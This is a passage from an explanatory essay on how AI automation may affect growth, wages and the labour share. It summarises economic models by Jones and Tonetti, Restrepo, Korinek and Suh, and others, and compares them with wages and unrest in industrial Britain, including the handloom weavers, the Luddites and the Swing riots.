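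*Past Automation and Future AI* (Balsinde 2026), a summary of a February talk by Jones and Tonetti, presents the delay as time for humanity to deal with inequality, political economy and the dangers of AI. Tom Davidson similarly argues that a slow process gives people a chance to respond. But growth figures would give them little warning, because for most of a century a country heading for a labour share of zero would grow much like one heading for a labour share of 100%.

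Income shares might give an earlier sign, but so far they have shifted toward capital. In Jones and Tonetti's data, the capital share of private business rose from 33% in 2000 to 42% in 2023, already above the level where the middle version settles. In the model, better machines lower the capital share, while automating more tasks raises it. Automation has had the larger effect this century, although some of the rise has other causes, such as the way business owners report their pay.

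The scarcity of human tasks also slows growth much more than it slows displacement. In all three versions, machines keep taking over tasks, at a slightly faster rate each year. Slow growth slows automation only indirectly, by leaving less money for research, and the high pay for scarce work gives each firm a stronger reason to automate it. In the version where machines end up doing everything, rising wages finally make machines cheaper than people for the last tasks.

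### If every machine improved like a computer

Jones and Tonetti also run the simulation assuming that machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, which is 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people, rather than 3.6 points. Growth then passes 6% a year by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite shortly before 2060 unless some essential tasks stay human forever. No real economy can have infinite income, so this result is best read as growth exceeding what the model can describe.

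*A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones 2026), presented to Stanford alumni in May, includes an updated run in which growth reaches 13% by 2040. The speed-up is behind schedule. The March simulation starts in 2020 with growth of 4.2% a year, but American output per hour rose by 2.4% in the year to the third quarter of 2026.

In the middle version of the future, one number decides whether growth explodes. Jones and Tonetti call it Φ, and it measures how strongly new ideas feed back into further growth. Above 1, growth runs away. Below 1, it settles at a constant rate, which is Φ/(1 − Φ) times the growth of the population. They estimate Φ roughly as

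(human improvement + automation rate/(1 − σ)) / growth of total output

With the historical figures, this is (0.5 + 1.7/0.7)/3, or close to 1. The paper's exact value is 0.95, so even the slow calibration reaches growth of 19% a year, though it takes centuries. The computer calibration gives about 2.

When Φ is near 1, small errors make a large difference to long-run growth. If ChatGPT overestimated past automation by a factor of two, Φ would be about 0.57 and long-run growth about 1.3% a year. If it underestimated past automation by a tenth, Φ would exceed 1 and growth would eventually explode. The simulation therefore supports the claim that weak links delay an acceleration, but hardly any claim about where the acceleration leads.

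### Would the weak links stay human?

The most direct objection comes from Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*. In the model, a new idea improves machines across all tasks in a fixed pattern. In reality, the more a bottleneck costs, the more money inventors can make by removing it, so they would concentrate on the tasks that hold up growth.

This seems right but incomplete, because the incentive is not new. Firms have always had the most to gain from automating their most expensive work, and the historical figures already include their efforts. Money shortens bottlenecks, but removing them still takes time. Jones's example is the self-driving car, which has taken more than twenty years since the American defence research agency DARPA held its races in the 2000s, despite the huge financial reward for whoever succeeded first.

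Coey also objects that the model lumps AI research together with all other research, so it cannot represent AI that improves itself. It bases research productivity on the past, though AI may be changing it. It has no "digital workers", a stock of AI labour that can grow much faster than the human workforce. And it treats people and machines as alternatives within each task, though a person using AI may get through a bottleneck faster than either could alone. That would help both growth and workers, since people would still be needed while the bottleneck eased. Coey admits that suggesting extensions is far easier than building a model that includes them.

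Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model the self-improvement of AI, including several kinds of research that speed each other up. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research, together with 5% automation elsewhere, leads to explosive growth within six years. They find that bottlenecks do not prevent this if machines take over tasks fast enough. They therefore largely agree with Jones and Tonetti about the mechanism but disagree about the speed.

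Competition could weaken the research flywheel. In *Bridging Distant Ideas*, Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci (2026) find that when AI does a large share of research tasks, rivals overtake each invention so quickly that firms may turn to safer, smaller improvements. Knowledge can still grow faster in their model because the small improvements arrive more often.

The blog Bayesian Investor argued in July that σ stops mattering once the weak links are no longer human labour. It forecasts that robots will do general physical work as well as a typical person by around the end of this decade, and that growth will reach at least 30% by 2040. Energy would then be a more likely bottleneck than people. The end-of-decade date is a bold guess, given how far robots would have to spread in a few years. But the reasoning about σ is sound, as the robots in the two-task example show.

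Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026), in *Data-Driven Automation*, give a reason why machines might take over scarce human tasks even if nobody sets out to automate them. In their model, the work people do produces data, such as recordings of calls or legal files, that machines learn from. When tasks are strong complements, the economy has to keep producing the ones that machines do badly, so data about those tasks accumulates until machines learn to do them too.

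A low σ raises wages when the set of machines is fixed, as in the two-task example, but it leads to full automation in the long run when machines learn from the work. The second result reverses the usual view of weak links. Human tasks disappear quickly enough for the economy to escape the slowdown Baumol described, and wages rise at first and then stagnate. When the model includes investment, growth explodes while wages stay flat, so the labour share falls towards zero.

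Farboodi and colleagues agree with Jones and Tonetti that automating the last human tasks takes a long time. Without investment, the share of tasks that people do shrinks according to a power law, so each halving takes longer than the last. If people do 20% of tasks after ten years and the share falls in inverse proportion to time, they do 10% after twenty years, 5% after forty and 2.5% after eighty. Machines could do these remaining tasks, but computing power is more useful elsewhere. People therefore stay in work for a long time, but the price of a machine limits their wages.

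### Bottlenecks in software work in 2026

Software is currently the best place to look for weak links because AI has sped up one part of the job so much. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) reports a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang in which AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match.

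This is roughly what the theory predicts. At σ = 0.3, multiplying the amount of code by 2.8 raises releases by 30% if coding accounts for about half the cost of a release. In that case, infinitely fast coding would raise releases by only 35% in total, so most of the benefit has already been realized. At σ = 0.5, the same calculation puts coding at 36% of the cost and the maximum increase in releases at 56%. Either way, more progress in writing code would help less than progress in testing it, deciding what to build and finding people who want it. The calculation assumes that the largest gain in coding and the gain in releases belong to the same developers, which may not be true, and that the other steps have not sped up at all.

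*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. Proposed code changes per developer doubled, and the share that the firm later reversed did not rise, so human review, a plausible bottleneck, had not visibly broken down. But the number of changes is weak evidence of whether customers got anything more, and the gap that Demirer, Musolff and Yang found may arise after the code is finished.

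Google DeepMind's experience looks similar. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that AI wrote most of the company's production code in October, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, and the company saw no significant speed-up in its AI progress. This falls far short of the complete automation of software research in Davidson and colleagues' simulation. But in an interview a few weeks later, Google DeepMind's Koray Kavukcuoglu called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains.

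The 88% figure does not measure how much human work each change needed. A change that an engineer spent a day on counts the same as one that an engineer approved in a minute. If the typical contribution is shrinking towards a minute, the company needs far fewer people, even though nearly every change still requires one.

### A high labour share for a few

In Jones and Tonetti's simulation, a high labour share means good wages for everybody because workers are interchangeable. When machines take over a task, the people who did it spread out across the remaining tasks. Real workers cannot always do this. Suppose 100 workers produce 100 units of output and receive 60% of it, or 0.6 each. Output then doubles and the labour share stays at 60%, but only ten workers can do the scarce tasks, and they earn 90% of all wages. Those ten get 10.8 each, and the other 90 get 0.13 each, nearly 80% less than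 before.

Jones expects AI to divide workers in this way. In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, yet there are now more of them, and their pay has risen. Radiologists do more than read scans, so a machine that reads scans makes the rest of their work more valuable. By contrast, AI may do every part of an Uber driver's job, in which case drivers' pay would fall. Jones notes that labour is the main thing many people have to trade for what they consume, and suggests that a much richer country could afford more redistribution. That may be true, but workers would lose the leverage their labour gives them and rely instead on payments that depend on politics.

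Workers with scarce skills would have plenty of leverage. They could stop production, as the port guards in Los Angeles could, and a government would need their taxes. But they probably would not use this leverage to help anyone else, since the West Coast dockworkers did little for casual workers in 1960.

More people would benefit if the lasting human tasks were ones that many could learn. The economist Benjamin Jones, in Kellogg Insight's *To Thrive Alongside AI, Find the Bottlenecks*, argues that automation always creates new bottlenecks that only people can clear, and that these can support meaningful, well-paid work. He worries about one exception, mediocre AI, much as Acemoglu and Restrepo worry about "so-so technologies". Charles Jones and Tonetti's examples of work that should stay human for several decades include sitting with a dementia patient through a confused night, running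 a kindergarten class, rewiring an old building and playing professional sport. Of these, only professional sport is limited to a tiny elite.

But a task can be essential to the people it serves without being essential to firms or governments. Bayesian Investor accepts that humans might still do dementia care, but doubts that such tasks will be "needed for expanding Elon Musk's empire". A strike by kindergarten teachers puts pressure on employers today because parents have to stay home with their children. It would put little pressure on employers if most of those parents no longer had jobs.

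## Restrepo's AGI economy: the labour share when computers can do all work

In Jones and Tonetti's model, workers keep their pay for decades because machines do some essential tasks badly or not at all. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, instead considers an economy where computers can do every kind of work. In his model people still earn wages, quite possibly higher than before, but their share of national income shrinks towards zero.

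### Bottleneck and supplementary work

Restrepo assumes that somebody develops artificial general intelligence (AGI) and that the world's compute keeps growing without limit. He defines AGI as the knowledge of how to do any valuable work with a finite amount of compute. "Compute" here also includes the energy and machinery for physical work. Both assumptions are needed, because a hospital that knew how to run an artificial surgeon might still be unable to afford the chips.

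Restrepo then divides work into bottleneck and supplementary work. A growing economy needs more and more bottleneck work, and if the supply stays fixed, its price rises without limit. His examples include energy, food, science, delivery and policing. The supply of supplementary work can stay fixed without holding back growth or making that work prohibitively expensive. His examples include crafts, literature, hospitality, customer support and the work of judges, and he suspects that academic economics is also supplementary.

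Restrepo uses "bottleneck" to mean work that growth requires, whether people or computers do it. The term is confusing because most people use it for the step that AI cannot do yet. Benzell and Fradkin report in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?* that economists at the conference where Restrepo presented the paper urged him to rename the concept.

Suppose computers do everything except repair power lines. The rest of the economy grows while the number of repairers stays the same, so an hour of repair work becomes more expensive. Replacing a repairer takes compute that could earn, say, $2,000 an hour elsewhere. Firms keep employing people while repairers cost $50 an hour, but start using machines once they cost $2,000, and the price stops rising. Restrepo proves that this eventually happens to every bottleneck. The price of supplementary work may never rise that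 high, so firms may never automate some of it.

This would weaken strikes. The port guards in Los Angeles had power because everything else would have stopped without them. Restrepo writes that the economy would collapse if half of all workers stopped working today, but "In the AGI world, we would not be missed." In his model, the only jobs that are still done entirely by people are ones that growth can continue without.

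### Why comparative advantage does not keep computers out

Economists' standard objection is that people would keep the work in which they have a comparative advantage, even if computers were better at everything. David Ricardo used this principle two centuries ago to show that two countries gain from trade when each specializes in the goods it can make by giving up less of other goods than its partner would.

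Restrepo replies that Ricardo's principle doesn't require both sides to specialise. If one country is large enough, it makes both goods and sets their relative price.

For example, suppose every unit of output needs one plan and one repair. Each of 100 people can make one plan or do one repair a day, and a computer can make ten plans or do two repairs. A computer gives up five plans for each repair it does, while a person gives up only one, so people have the comparative advantage in repairs.

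| Computers | Output | Repairs done by computers | Wage per person | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 0% | 0.50 | 100% |
| 20 | 117 | 14% | 0.83 | 71% |
| 1,000 | 1,750 | 94% | 0.83 | 5% |
| 10,000 | 16,750 | 99% | 0.83 | 0.5% |

In the last three rows, all the people do repairs, in line with Ricardo's principle of comparative advantage. But if people did all the repairs, 1,000 computers would produce 10,000 plans with only 100 repairs to go with them, and 9,900 plans would be useless. So most of the computers do repairs too.

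A person who does one repair saves half a day of a computer's time, and so earns what a computer earns in half a day. Adding more computers cannot raise that wage, because any firm asked to pay more would use a computer instead. It doesn't push the wage to zero either, because the computer can always be used for other valuable work. Output keeps growing while the wage doesn't, so the labour share tends to zero. People in supplementary jobs that haven't been automated earn even less than it would cost to replace them with computers, so firms have no reason to replace them.

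Wages in the table are higher with computers than without them. Restrepo shows that this holds for workers as a group if compute and human skill are the only scarce resources. Some workers could always move to a zone without AGI and produce what people produced before. But a competitive market uses workers efficiently, so moving would not pay better than their current jobs.

However, Restrepo's starting point is an economy with no compute. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) object in *Discussion* that workers could still lose by moving from today's partial automation to full automation. In the earlier two-task example, the robots cut wages by more than half, though workers ended up better off than at the start.

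### How much of the world's computing do people do?

In the long run in Restrepo's model, the labour share cannot exceed people's share of all computing capacity, counting each worker as the compute needed to replace them. To illustrate the size of this limit, he cites estimates that a brain can perform 10^16 to 10^18 operations per second, and all the world's computers together 10^21.

At the lower figure, eight billion people together perform 8 × 10^25 operations per second. Computing capacity would have to grow 80,000-fold to match that, or about 16 doublings. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in early 2026 that the world's AI computing capacity was doubling about every seven months. The table counts from early 2023, the date of the estimate behind Restrepo's 10^21, and includes a slower pace for comparison.

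| Compute (operations per second) | People's share of the total | Year, if compute doubles every 7 months | Year, if it doubles every 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^21 | 99.999% | 2023 | 2023 |
| 8 × 10^25 | 50% | 2032 | 2055 |
| 8 × 10^27 | 1% | 2036 | 2069 |

If a brain does 10^18 operations per second instead, the dates are about four years later at the fast pace and 13 years later at the slow one. Lichtenberg (2026), in *A Yale economist says AGI won't automate most jobs*, mistakenly gives 10^18 as the figure for all human brains combined, which would mean that computers passed humanity's total computing power years ago.

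The seven-month pace probably cannot last, because much of it comes from buying more chips, and companies cannot keep doubling their budgets. Thompson and colleagues add that chips are improving more slowly. Ordinary processors got 52% faster each year between 1994 and 2003, but only 4% faster each year between 2015 and 2018. Better software has made up for a lot of this slowdown. Thompson and colleagues cite an estimate that software advances from 2014 to 2023 improved language models as much as a 22,000-fold increase in compute would have. In Restrepo's model, such software reduces the compute needed to replace each worker, so labour's share of income falls even if nobody buys more chips.

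None of these dates is a forecast of the labour share, because the limit applies only after AGI exists and computers do all the bottleneck work. In the first row, people hold nearly all the capacity, yet a large part of national income already goes to the owners of capital.

Brain operations are also a poor measure of the computing power needed to replace a worker. A computer adds two numbers in a single operation, while a brain may use the equivalent of billions. For other work, software may need far more operations than a brain does. The eight billion people include children and pensioners, and most people with jobs work for about a quarter of the week, while data centres run around the clock. But even if these corrections changed the estimate by a factor of a thousand, the dates would move by only ten doublings, or about six years at the fast pace.

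### Wages that rise before they collapse

Restrepo mostly describes where such an economy ends up. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, simulate how wages might change along the way. They rank tasks by how much compute a machine needs to do them, and assume that machines can do steadily more demanding tasks over time.

At first, automation raises wages, because machines are plentiful and people can concentrate on fewer tasks. Later, wages fall because too many people crowd into the remaining tasks. Suppose there are ten machines for every worker, and each machine does as much work as a person. People stay scarce until machines can do ten elevenths of all tasks, or 91%. After that, some people have to do the same tasks as machines and can earn only what a machine earns. The 91% threshold doesn't depend on σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks. But when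 σ is 0.2, wages start to fall sharply earlier, when machines can do about 83% of tasks, and lose roughly 85% of their value.

| Scenario | What machines take over | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks each year | rise by about 2% a year |
| AGI in 20 years | every task within 20 years | rise slightly, then collapse before year 20 |
| AGI in 5 years | every task within 5 years | collapse after about 3 years |
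| Burst of automation | many tasks quickly, the hardest ones slowly | collapse early, recover from about year 9 |

By the model's formulas, the collapse leaves wages 64% below their starting level. Meanwhile, the economy's long-run growth reaches up to 18% a year in the two AGI scenarios.

The timing depends on how fast automation proceeds relative to investment. Automation makes capital more profitable, so people build more of it, and more capital makes the remaining human tasks more valuable. With Korinek and Suh's numbers, wages grow fastest when machines take over 9% of the remaining tasks each year. Above that rate, wage growth slows, and above 18%, wages drop to the machines' level and stay there.

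Those thresholds are high because they come from an economy whose capital can grow by 18% a year. If capital could grow by only 4% a year, the same formulas would give thresholds of 2% and 4%. Jones and Tonetti's estimate for the past is 1.7%, so automation might not have to accelerate enormously to hurt wages.

This investment feedback protects wages rather than jobs, and only while some tasks remain for people. In the burst scenario, it eventually restores wages after several bad years. Korinek and Suh also consider reserving some jobs for people, such as priest and judge. With enough of these "nostalgic jobs", wages can keep growing even when machines could do everything, but somebody has to make and enforce the rule that reserves them.

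Rising wages do not show that the danger has passed. In *Resolving the automation paradox*, Autor and Kausik (2026) estimate that a lower labour share would currently raise average wages in all twelve rich countries they studied. They attribute about 16% of American wage growth between 1954 and 2019 to the falling labour share. If they are right, these countries are still on the rising side of Korinek and Suh's curve, where workers have little reason to object to automation.

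Restrepo adds that the effect on wages depends on whether compute or software is holding automation back. If the software exists but compute is scarce, computers take over work gradually and total wages rise throughout. If compute is plentiful and firms are waiting for the software, each breakthrough can suddenly cut a group's pay. In June 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel noted that Nvidia's H100 chip cost more to rent than three years earlier, although newer chips are much better. That suggests compute was the scarcer of the two in mid-2026, which is the gentler case for workers. Replacing people may also stay too expensive for many tasks for a long time. Thompson and colleagues cite a study of computer vision in which people would remain cheaper for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year.

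### Paying for a person

The cap on wages depends on the assumption that enough compute can replace anybody. Thompson and colleagues doubt this for athletes, since people watch sport for the human struggle. In Patel's interview, the economist Alex Imas says he expects a broader "relational sector" of goods and services that people value partly because a person was involved. It would include the doctor who delivers a diagnosis, even if software does the rest of the job.

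Imas and his colleagues tested this by asking people how much of their own money they would pay for an art print. When there was only one copy, people offered much more for a print by a human artist than for one by AI. When there were 500 copies, they offered a lot less for the human print, but their offers for the AI print didn't change. Part of the premium for human work therefore disappears when the work isn't unique, which makes it harder to imagine a billion people living off that premium.

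Restrepo replies that a machine can make up for lacking the human touch by being far better at everything else. He imagines an AI therapist that knows its patient perfectly, never tires and is always available, and asks who would insist on a human one. He also asks whether parents would deny a sick child the best medical care because a machine provides it.

This is persuasive for medicine, where people mainly want to get well, but not for a football match or a ritual that requires a person. Seth Benzell gives the example of a Jewish ceremony in which the parents of a firstborn son pay five silver coins to a member of a priestly family. His co-host Andrey Fradkin can easily imagine a virtual priest, but Benzell points out that a human rabbi decides whether one counts.

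If customers insist on a person, the compute cap no longer applies, and pay can rise with the customers' incomes. The labour share then depends on the share of total income spent on such work. If owners consume 40% of what the economy produces and spend a quarter of that on human services, workers receive 10% of output, however large the economy becomes. If owners consume only 10%, still spend a quarter of that on human services, and put the rest into more machines, workers receive 2.5%. As Patel points out, using machines to build factories for other machines creates no demand for human baristas.

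Phil Trammell, Epoch AI's head of economics, expects the share to shrink for another reason: inventors will keep coming up with new things to buy. A Mongolian economist long ago might have predicted that once people had all the horses, yurts and yogurt they wanted, they would spend the rest of their money on singers. Instead, new products kept appearing, and singers still receive a negligible share of spending. Trammell admits that the share could go either way this time, and Imas says that nobody has collected the data needed to settle the question.

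Benzell and Fradkin are also wary of applying a result about the infinitely distant future to the next hundred years. Benzell puts the chance that the labour share falls below 1% within a century of AGI at under 10%. But he is more than 90% confident of a very large fall, perhaps to between 5% and 20%.

### When land and energy run short

In Restrepo's model, wages never fall towards zero because each extra computer is as productive as the last. That stops being true if production also needs something in fixed supply, such as land or rare minerals. Thompson and colleagues raise this objection. Restrepo concedes that his no-AGI zone would have to compete for such resources, but he expects AGI to expand the supply of land and energy.

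Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, thinks the effect could be severe. If landowners receive a tenth of all income, the standard formula he uses implies that doubling both labour (human and artificial) and the number of machines on the same land lowers wages by about 7%, and that ten such doublings halve them.

Better technology can offset this, and Barnett expects it to do so for many years. But he argues that technology cannot improve for ever, because productivity growth of 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply output by more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once progress slows, wages fall towards the cost of sustaining the cheapest worker, which with AGI is the price of a computer's electricity rather than, as in the past, a person's food.

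Barnett puts the chance of wages falling below subsistence at one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100, though he says these are guesses. The 20-year figure depends on AGI arriving soon and on AI workers multiplying much faster than railways and factories did. Wages also eventually fall in Korinek and Suh's business-as-usual simulation when a fixed resource earns a tenth of income. They peak after about ten years, and after 25 years people are no longer scarcer than machines.

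### Could people own the machines instead?

Barnett thinks people could live on dividends, welfare or charity rather than starve, as many pensioners do now. If people own the AI systems, the income that used to go to workers still goes to people, and it may be far larger. Wiblin raised this point with the computer scientist David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, in an interview recorded in August 2025.

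Duvenaud answered with the example of the English aristocracy. Before the Industrial Revolution, aristocrats owned the land, had all the political connections and knew many of the entrepreneurs, but they mostly missed out on the huge new source of wealth that grew up around them. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) explains that factories earned much higher returns than land and were easier to multiply, so industrialists who started with less soon overtook the landowners.

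The analogy shows that owning today's capital is different from owning tomorrow's, but not that owners lose what they have. A landowner in 1800 could buy canal shares, and someone with an index fund today automatically buys into many new companies once they are listed. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the same essay adds that aristocrats were individuals with differing interests, and did not all have a reason to keep other groups out of power.

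Duvenaud's other example, the monarchy, is more worrying. Kings once owned everything and held absolute power, but ended up as figureheads. He imagines a small population that nominally owns an economy hundreds or thousands of times larger than today's, but produces nothing in it and doesn't make its decisions. He thinks life could be very comfortable for a long time. The danger comes when land or energy runs short and others ask why a few people should keep an acre that could support millions of digital minds. Duvenaud says he has no decisive argument, and that people might keep collecting a small rent forever.

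Trammell worries about which people would own the machines. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel (2025) start from the economist Thomas Piketty's claim that wealth concentrates over time because the rich save more and earn higher returns. They think he was wrong about the past because, when the rich built more factories, workers became scarcer relative to machines, so wages rose and returns fell. If machines can replace workers, building more of them no longer has this effect.

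Suppose two families start with the same wealth and both earn 10% a year. One reinvests 80% of its income and the other 40%. After 50 years, the first family is 6.6 times as rich as the second. Both are much richer than before, but the second family's share of their combined wealth has fallen from half to about 13%, and it never earns a wage that could help it catch up.

Families would also start out unequal. Trammell and Patel put the American Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 (everyone has the same) to 1 (one person has everything), at 0.42 for income, 0.75 for wealth and over 0.9 for shares in listed companies. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own. The poorer half hold about half of their wealth in property, mostly ordinary homes that will be of little use to an automated economy. Many of the fastest-growing AI companies are private, so small savers cannot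 buy their shares directly.

A worker needs $1.2 million in capital earning 5% a year to replace a $60,000 wage. The median American family's net worth, including its home, was about $193,000 in 2022. Higher returns after automation would reduce the sum needed, but people have to buy capital while they still have wages to save from. Trammell and Patel conclude that, unless the rich become far more generous, only a highly progressive worldwide tax on capital or capital income could stop inequality from becoming extreme.

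Even widespread ownership of AI companies would not slow automation. People who live on dividends from these companies gain when the companies replace more workers, so they have a reason to vote against anything that slows automation.

### Income, control and political influence

Shareholders receive an income, but don't necessarily have any say in how the company behaves. Suppose the public owns 90% of an AI company with one vote per share, and its founder owns 10% with ten votes per share. The public receives 90% of the dividends, but the founder has 53% of the votes. Several large technology companies have share structures like this.

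In *Controlling the capital after AGI*, Trammell and Ho (2026) compare ways of spreading the gains from AGI by how much control each gives people. A basic income gives people money, but they can influence firms only through the laws their representatives pass. A state investment fund also lets the government vote as a shareholder, wherever in the world the company operates. If the state gives citizens their own shares, they receive dividends directly and can vote at company meetings, though millions of small shareholders would find it hard to act together.

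Political influence is a separate matter, because a citizen with no shares can still vote, while a very rich shareholder can fund campaigns and hire lobbyists. Thompson and colleagues warn that the owners of AGI companies could gain overwhelming political power. If they did, workers might not even receive the wages they would earn in Restrepo's competitive market, and small shareholders' rights might be worth less than they expected. Property rights depend on the government to enforce them, and the history of oil states gives some idea of how governments behave when they need little from their citizens.

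Trammell and Ho think the usual pessimism about this may be too fatalistic, since every rich country already supports many people who do no paid work. They also describe a way to give people something closer to the power to strike. Each citizen would own some valuable equipment, with a "kill switch" to shut it down. They admit the idea sounds cartoonish and would be very dangerous if done badly.

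A kill switch would restore leverage that dividends alone would not, because its owner could stop production even if nobody needed their work. Workers have the power to stop work simply because they have jobs, but someone would have to design and install the switches and stop companies from bypassing them. People would need to demand this while firms and governments still depended on their work.

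## Britain from 1780 to 1850: late wage gains, riots and the vote

Mill owners and farmers in early industrial Britain depended on their workers, but very few of those workers could vote. From 1800 to 1840, most of them gained little from the new machines. Some petitioned Parliament, while others smashed machines or burned their employers' barns. By 1900, real wages (wages adjusted for prices) were more than double their 1840 level, and most men could vote. People who expect the losers from AI to eventually recover often have this history in mind.

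### Engels' pause

Allen (2009) calls the decades when British wages lagged behind output *Engels' pause*, named after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of English workers in 1845. Between 1780 and 1840, output per worker grew by 46% and the average real wage by 12%. The worst years of this period were 1800 to 1830. Over the sixty years after 1840, output per worker grew by 90% and the real wage by 123%.

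| | Growth of output per worker, per year | Growth of real wage, per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.26% | 0.39% |
| 1800–1830 | 0.63% | 0.00% |
| 1830–1860 | 1.12% | 0.86% |
| 1860–1900 | 1.03% | 1.61% |

Labour's share of national income fell from about 60% in the late eighteenth century to about 50% in the middle of the nineteenth, and was back at its old level by 1900. Capital's share rose from 20% to over 40% and stayed there. So the share that workers regained came from landowners, whose rents were a shrinking part of national income.

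In Allen's explanation, workers and capital could not easily replace each other. He puts the elasticity of substitution (σ) between them at about 0.2. The inventions let each worker produce more, but only if there were enough mills, machines and houses. Capital became scarce, and the return on it rose from about 10% to over 20%. Workers on average saved nothing, while capitalists saved about a fifth of their profits. As profits grew, investment rose from 6% of output in 1760 to 11% in the 1830s. By mid-century there was enough capital for the new methods, and wages began to rise with productivity.

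The formula from the two-task economy can illustrate this, with workers and capital in place of the two tasks and σ at 0.5.

| | Output | Wages | Profits | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the inventions | 60 | 36 | 24 | 60% |
| Each worker becomes twice as productive | 86 | 37 | 49 | 43% |
| Capital then doubles | 120 | 72 | 48 | 60% |
| Capital doubles, and machines match the whole human workforce | 171 | 37 | 135 | 21% |

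In the second row, output is 43% higher and wages have hardly moved. Owners then invest their extra profits, and wages double once capital has doubled. With σ at 0.2, workers would be far worse off in the second row. British wages held up because capital was growing throughout.

Allen set the model's parameters using the income shares of 1770 and 1860, and it got the timing of the changes in between about right. When he removed population growth from the simulation, the pause disappeared, because owners no longer had to house and equip so many extra people.

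That last result matters for AI because AI systems that can do people's jobs would be like an enormous number of new workers. In Allen's model, an invention that makes workers more productive has the same effect as adding more workers.

Reinvested profits paid for mechanisation, so they did not slow it. They did protect wages, but only because each new mill or railway needed people to run it. In the last row of the table, owners also buy machines that do the workers' part of the work. Output doubles again from the second row, but wages stay at 37. Trammell and Patel expect the same in a fully automated economy.

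Even in Britain this took a long time. Someone who started work at fifteen in 1800 was 55 before wages began to rise steadily.

### The dispute over wages

Gregory Clark, who wrote *A Farewell to Alms*, thinks that workers were the main winners of the Industrial Revolution. By his estimates, wages grew faster and national income more slowly than in the figures above. Allen replies that Clark's price index is better than the older one in some respects and worse in others, and that an index built from the best parts of both stays close to the older one. Even Clark's wage series shows a pause, though a milder one. Allen also thinks Clark overestimates income in 1801, and so underestimates later growth, because he uses rents on new leases, which are higher than the average rent when rents are rising fast.

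Nicholas Crafts raises a different objection. He agrees that output per worker grew faster than what workers could buy with their wages, but finds that the labour share changed little. Both can be true if the things workers bought became more expensive relative to the things they made. Suppose a weaver's wage stays at £30 a year and the price of bread stays the same, while the price of cloth falls by a quarter and the weaver makes a third more of it. The cloth sells for the same total as before, so the weaver's share of it is unchanged, but the wage buys no more bread.

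Allen checked his result in current prices, and the labour share still fell, from 50% in 1801 to 45% in 1841, about half the fall in his main series. So it seems safe to say that most workers waited decades for a better standard of living, but it is less certain that this was because owners took the gains. Crafts adds that productivity grew only modestly in these years, which makes the period a poor guide to how very fast automation would affect the labour share.

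### The handloom weavers

The pause in wage growth never ended for handloom weavers, although they were doing well in the 1790s. Spinning machines had made cotton yarn cheap, but nobody yet had a practical machine for weaving it. Weaving was therefore the kind of bottleneck that Jones and Tonetti expect to support wages.

But weaving plain cotton was easy to learn, and people crowded into it. The statistician George Wood estimated that there were about 240,000 cotton handloom weavers in 1820, and that their earnings had fallen from around 20 shillings a week in 1806 to a little over 8. Britain had only about 14,000 power looms at the time, so most of that fall came before power looms were common. By 1830 a weaver earned about 6 shillings a week. By 1850 there were some 250,000 power looms and only about 43,000 handloom weavers.

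The low pay probably delayed the power loom, because a manufacturer saved little by replacing a weaver paid 6 shillings a week. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas would call this a "Pyrrhic resolution". It kept many weavers in work for another ten or twenty years, until better looms replaced them.

Weavers repeatedly asked Parliament for help, but the House of Commons rejected a minimum wage for them in 1808 and bills to regulate their pay in the 1830s. In 1841 a royal commission advised them to leave the trade and keep their children out of it. Many of their children found work in the mills, much as younger women found office work after telephone exchanges switched to dialling.

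### The Luddites

Other textile workers attacked the machines. In 1811, framework knitters in Nottinghamshire began breaking the knitting frames of employers who paid less than the customary rates or made shoddy stockings. They signed their threats with the name of an imaginary leader, Ned Ludd. In 1812 the attacks spread to the power-loom mills of Lancashire and to Yorkshire, where skilled men called croppers finished woollen cloth with hand shears.

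Parliament made frame-breaking punishable by death. The government sent about 12,000 soldiers to the affected counties, more than Wellington had taken to Portugal in 1808 to fight Napoleon's army. In January 1813 the authorities in York hanged 17 men.

The attacks won some knitters a temporary rise in pay, but they did not save the croppers' jobs. By one contemporary count, the number of machine-driven shears in Yorkshire rose from about 100 in 1806 to more than 1,400 in 1817, when fewer than a quarter of the county's 3,378 croppers had full-time work. In 1816, Luddites destroyed more than fifty lace machines at John Heathcoat's factory in Loughborough, and Heathcoat moved the business to Devon.

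### The Swing riots

Farm labourers had more success. They earned up to half of their winter income by threshing grain with hand flails, at a time of year when farms had little other work. A horse-powered threshing machine multiplied output per worker by about five, and a water-powered one by about ten.

In August 1830, labourers in Kent began to attack threshing machines. The unrest spread to 45 counties, with more than 3,000 incidents of arson, looting, machine-breaking and attacks on the authorities. Many of the threatening letters sent to farmers and landowners were signed "Captain Swing". Rioters attacked 514 threshing machines in the second half of 1830 alone.

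Historians have also blamed bad harvests, strained poor relief and news of revolution in France. Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, tested how much the machines mattered. They searched 60 regional newspapers for advertisements that mentioned a threshing machine, typically in the sale of a farm, and added machines listed in agricultural surveys. Across 9,674 parishes, riots broke out in 13.6% of those with no recorded machine and 26.1% of those with one.

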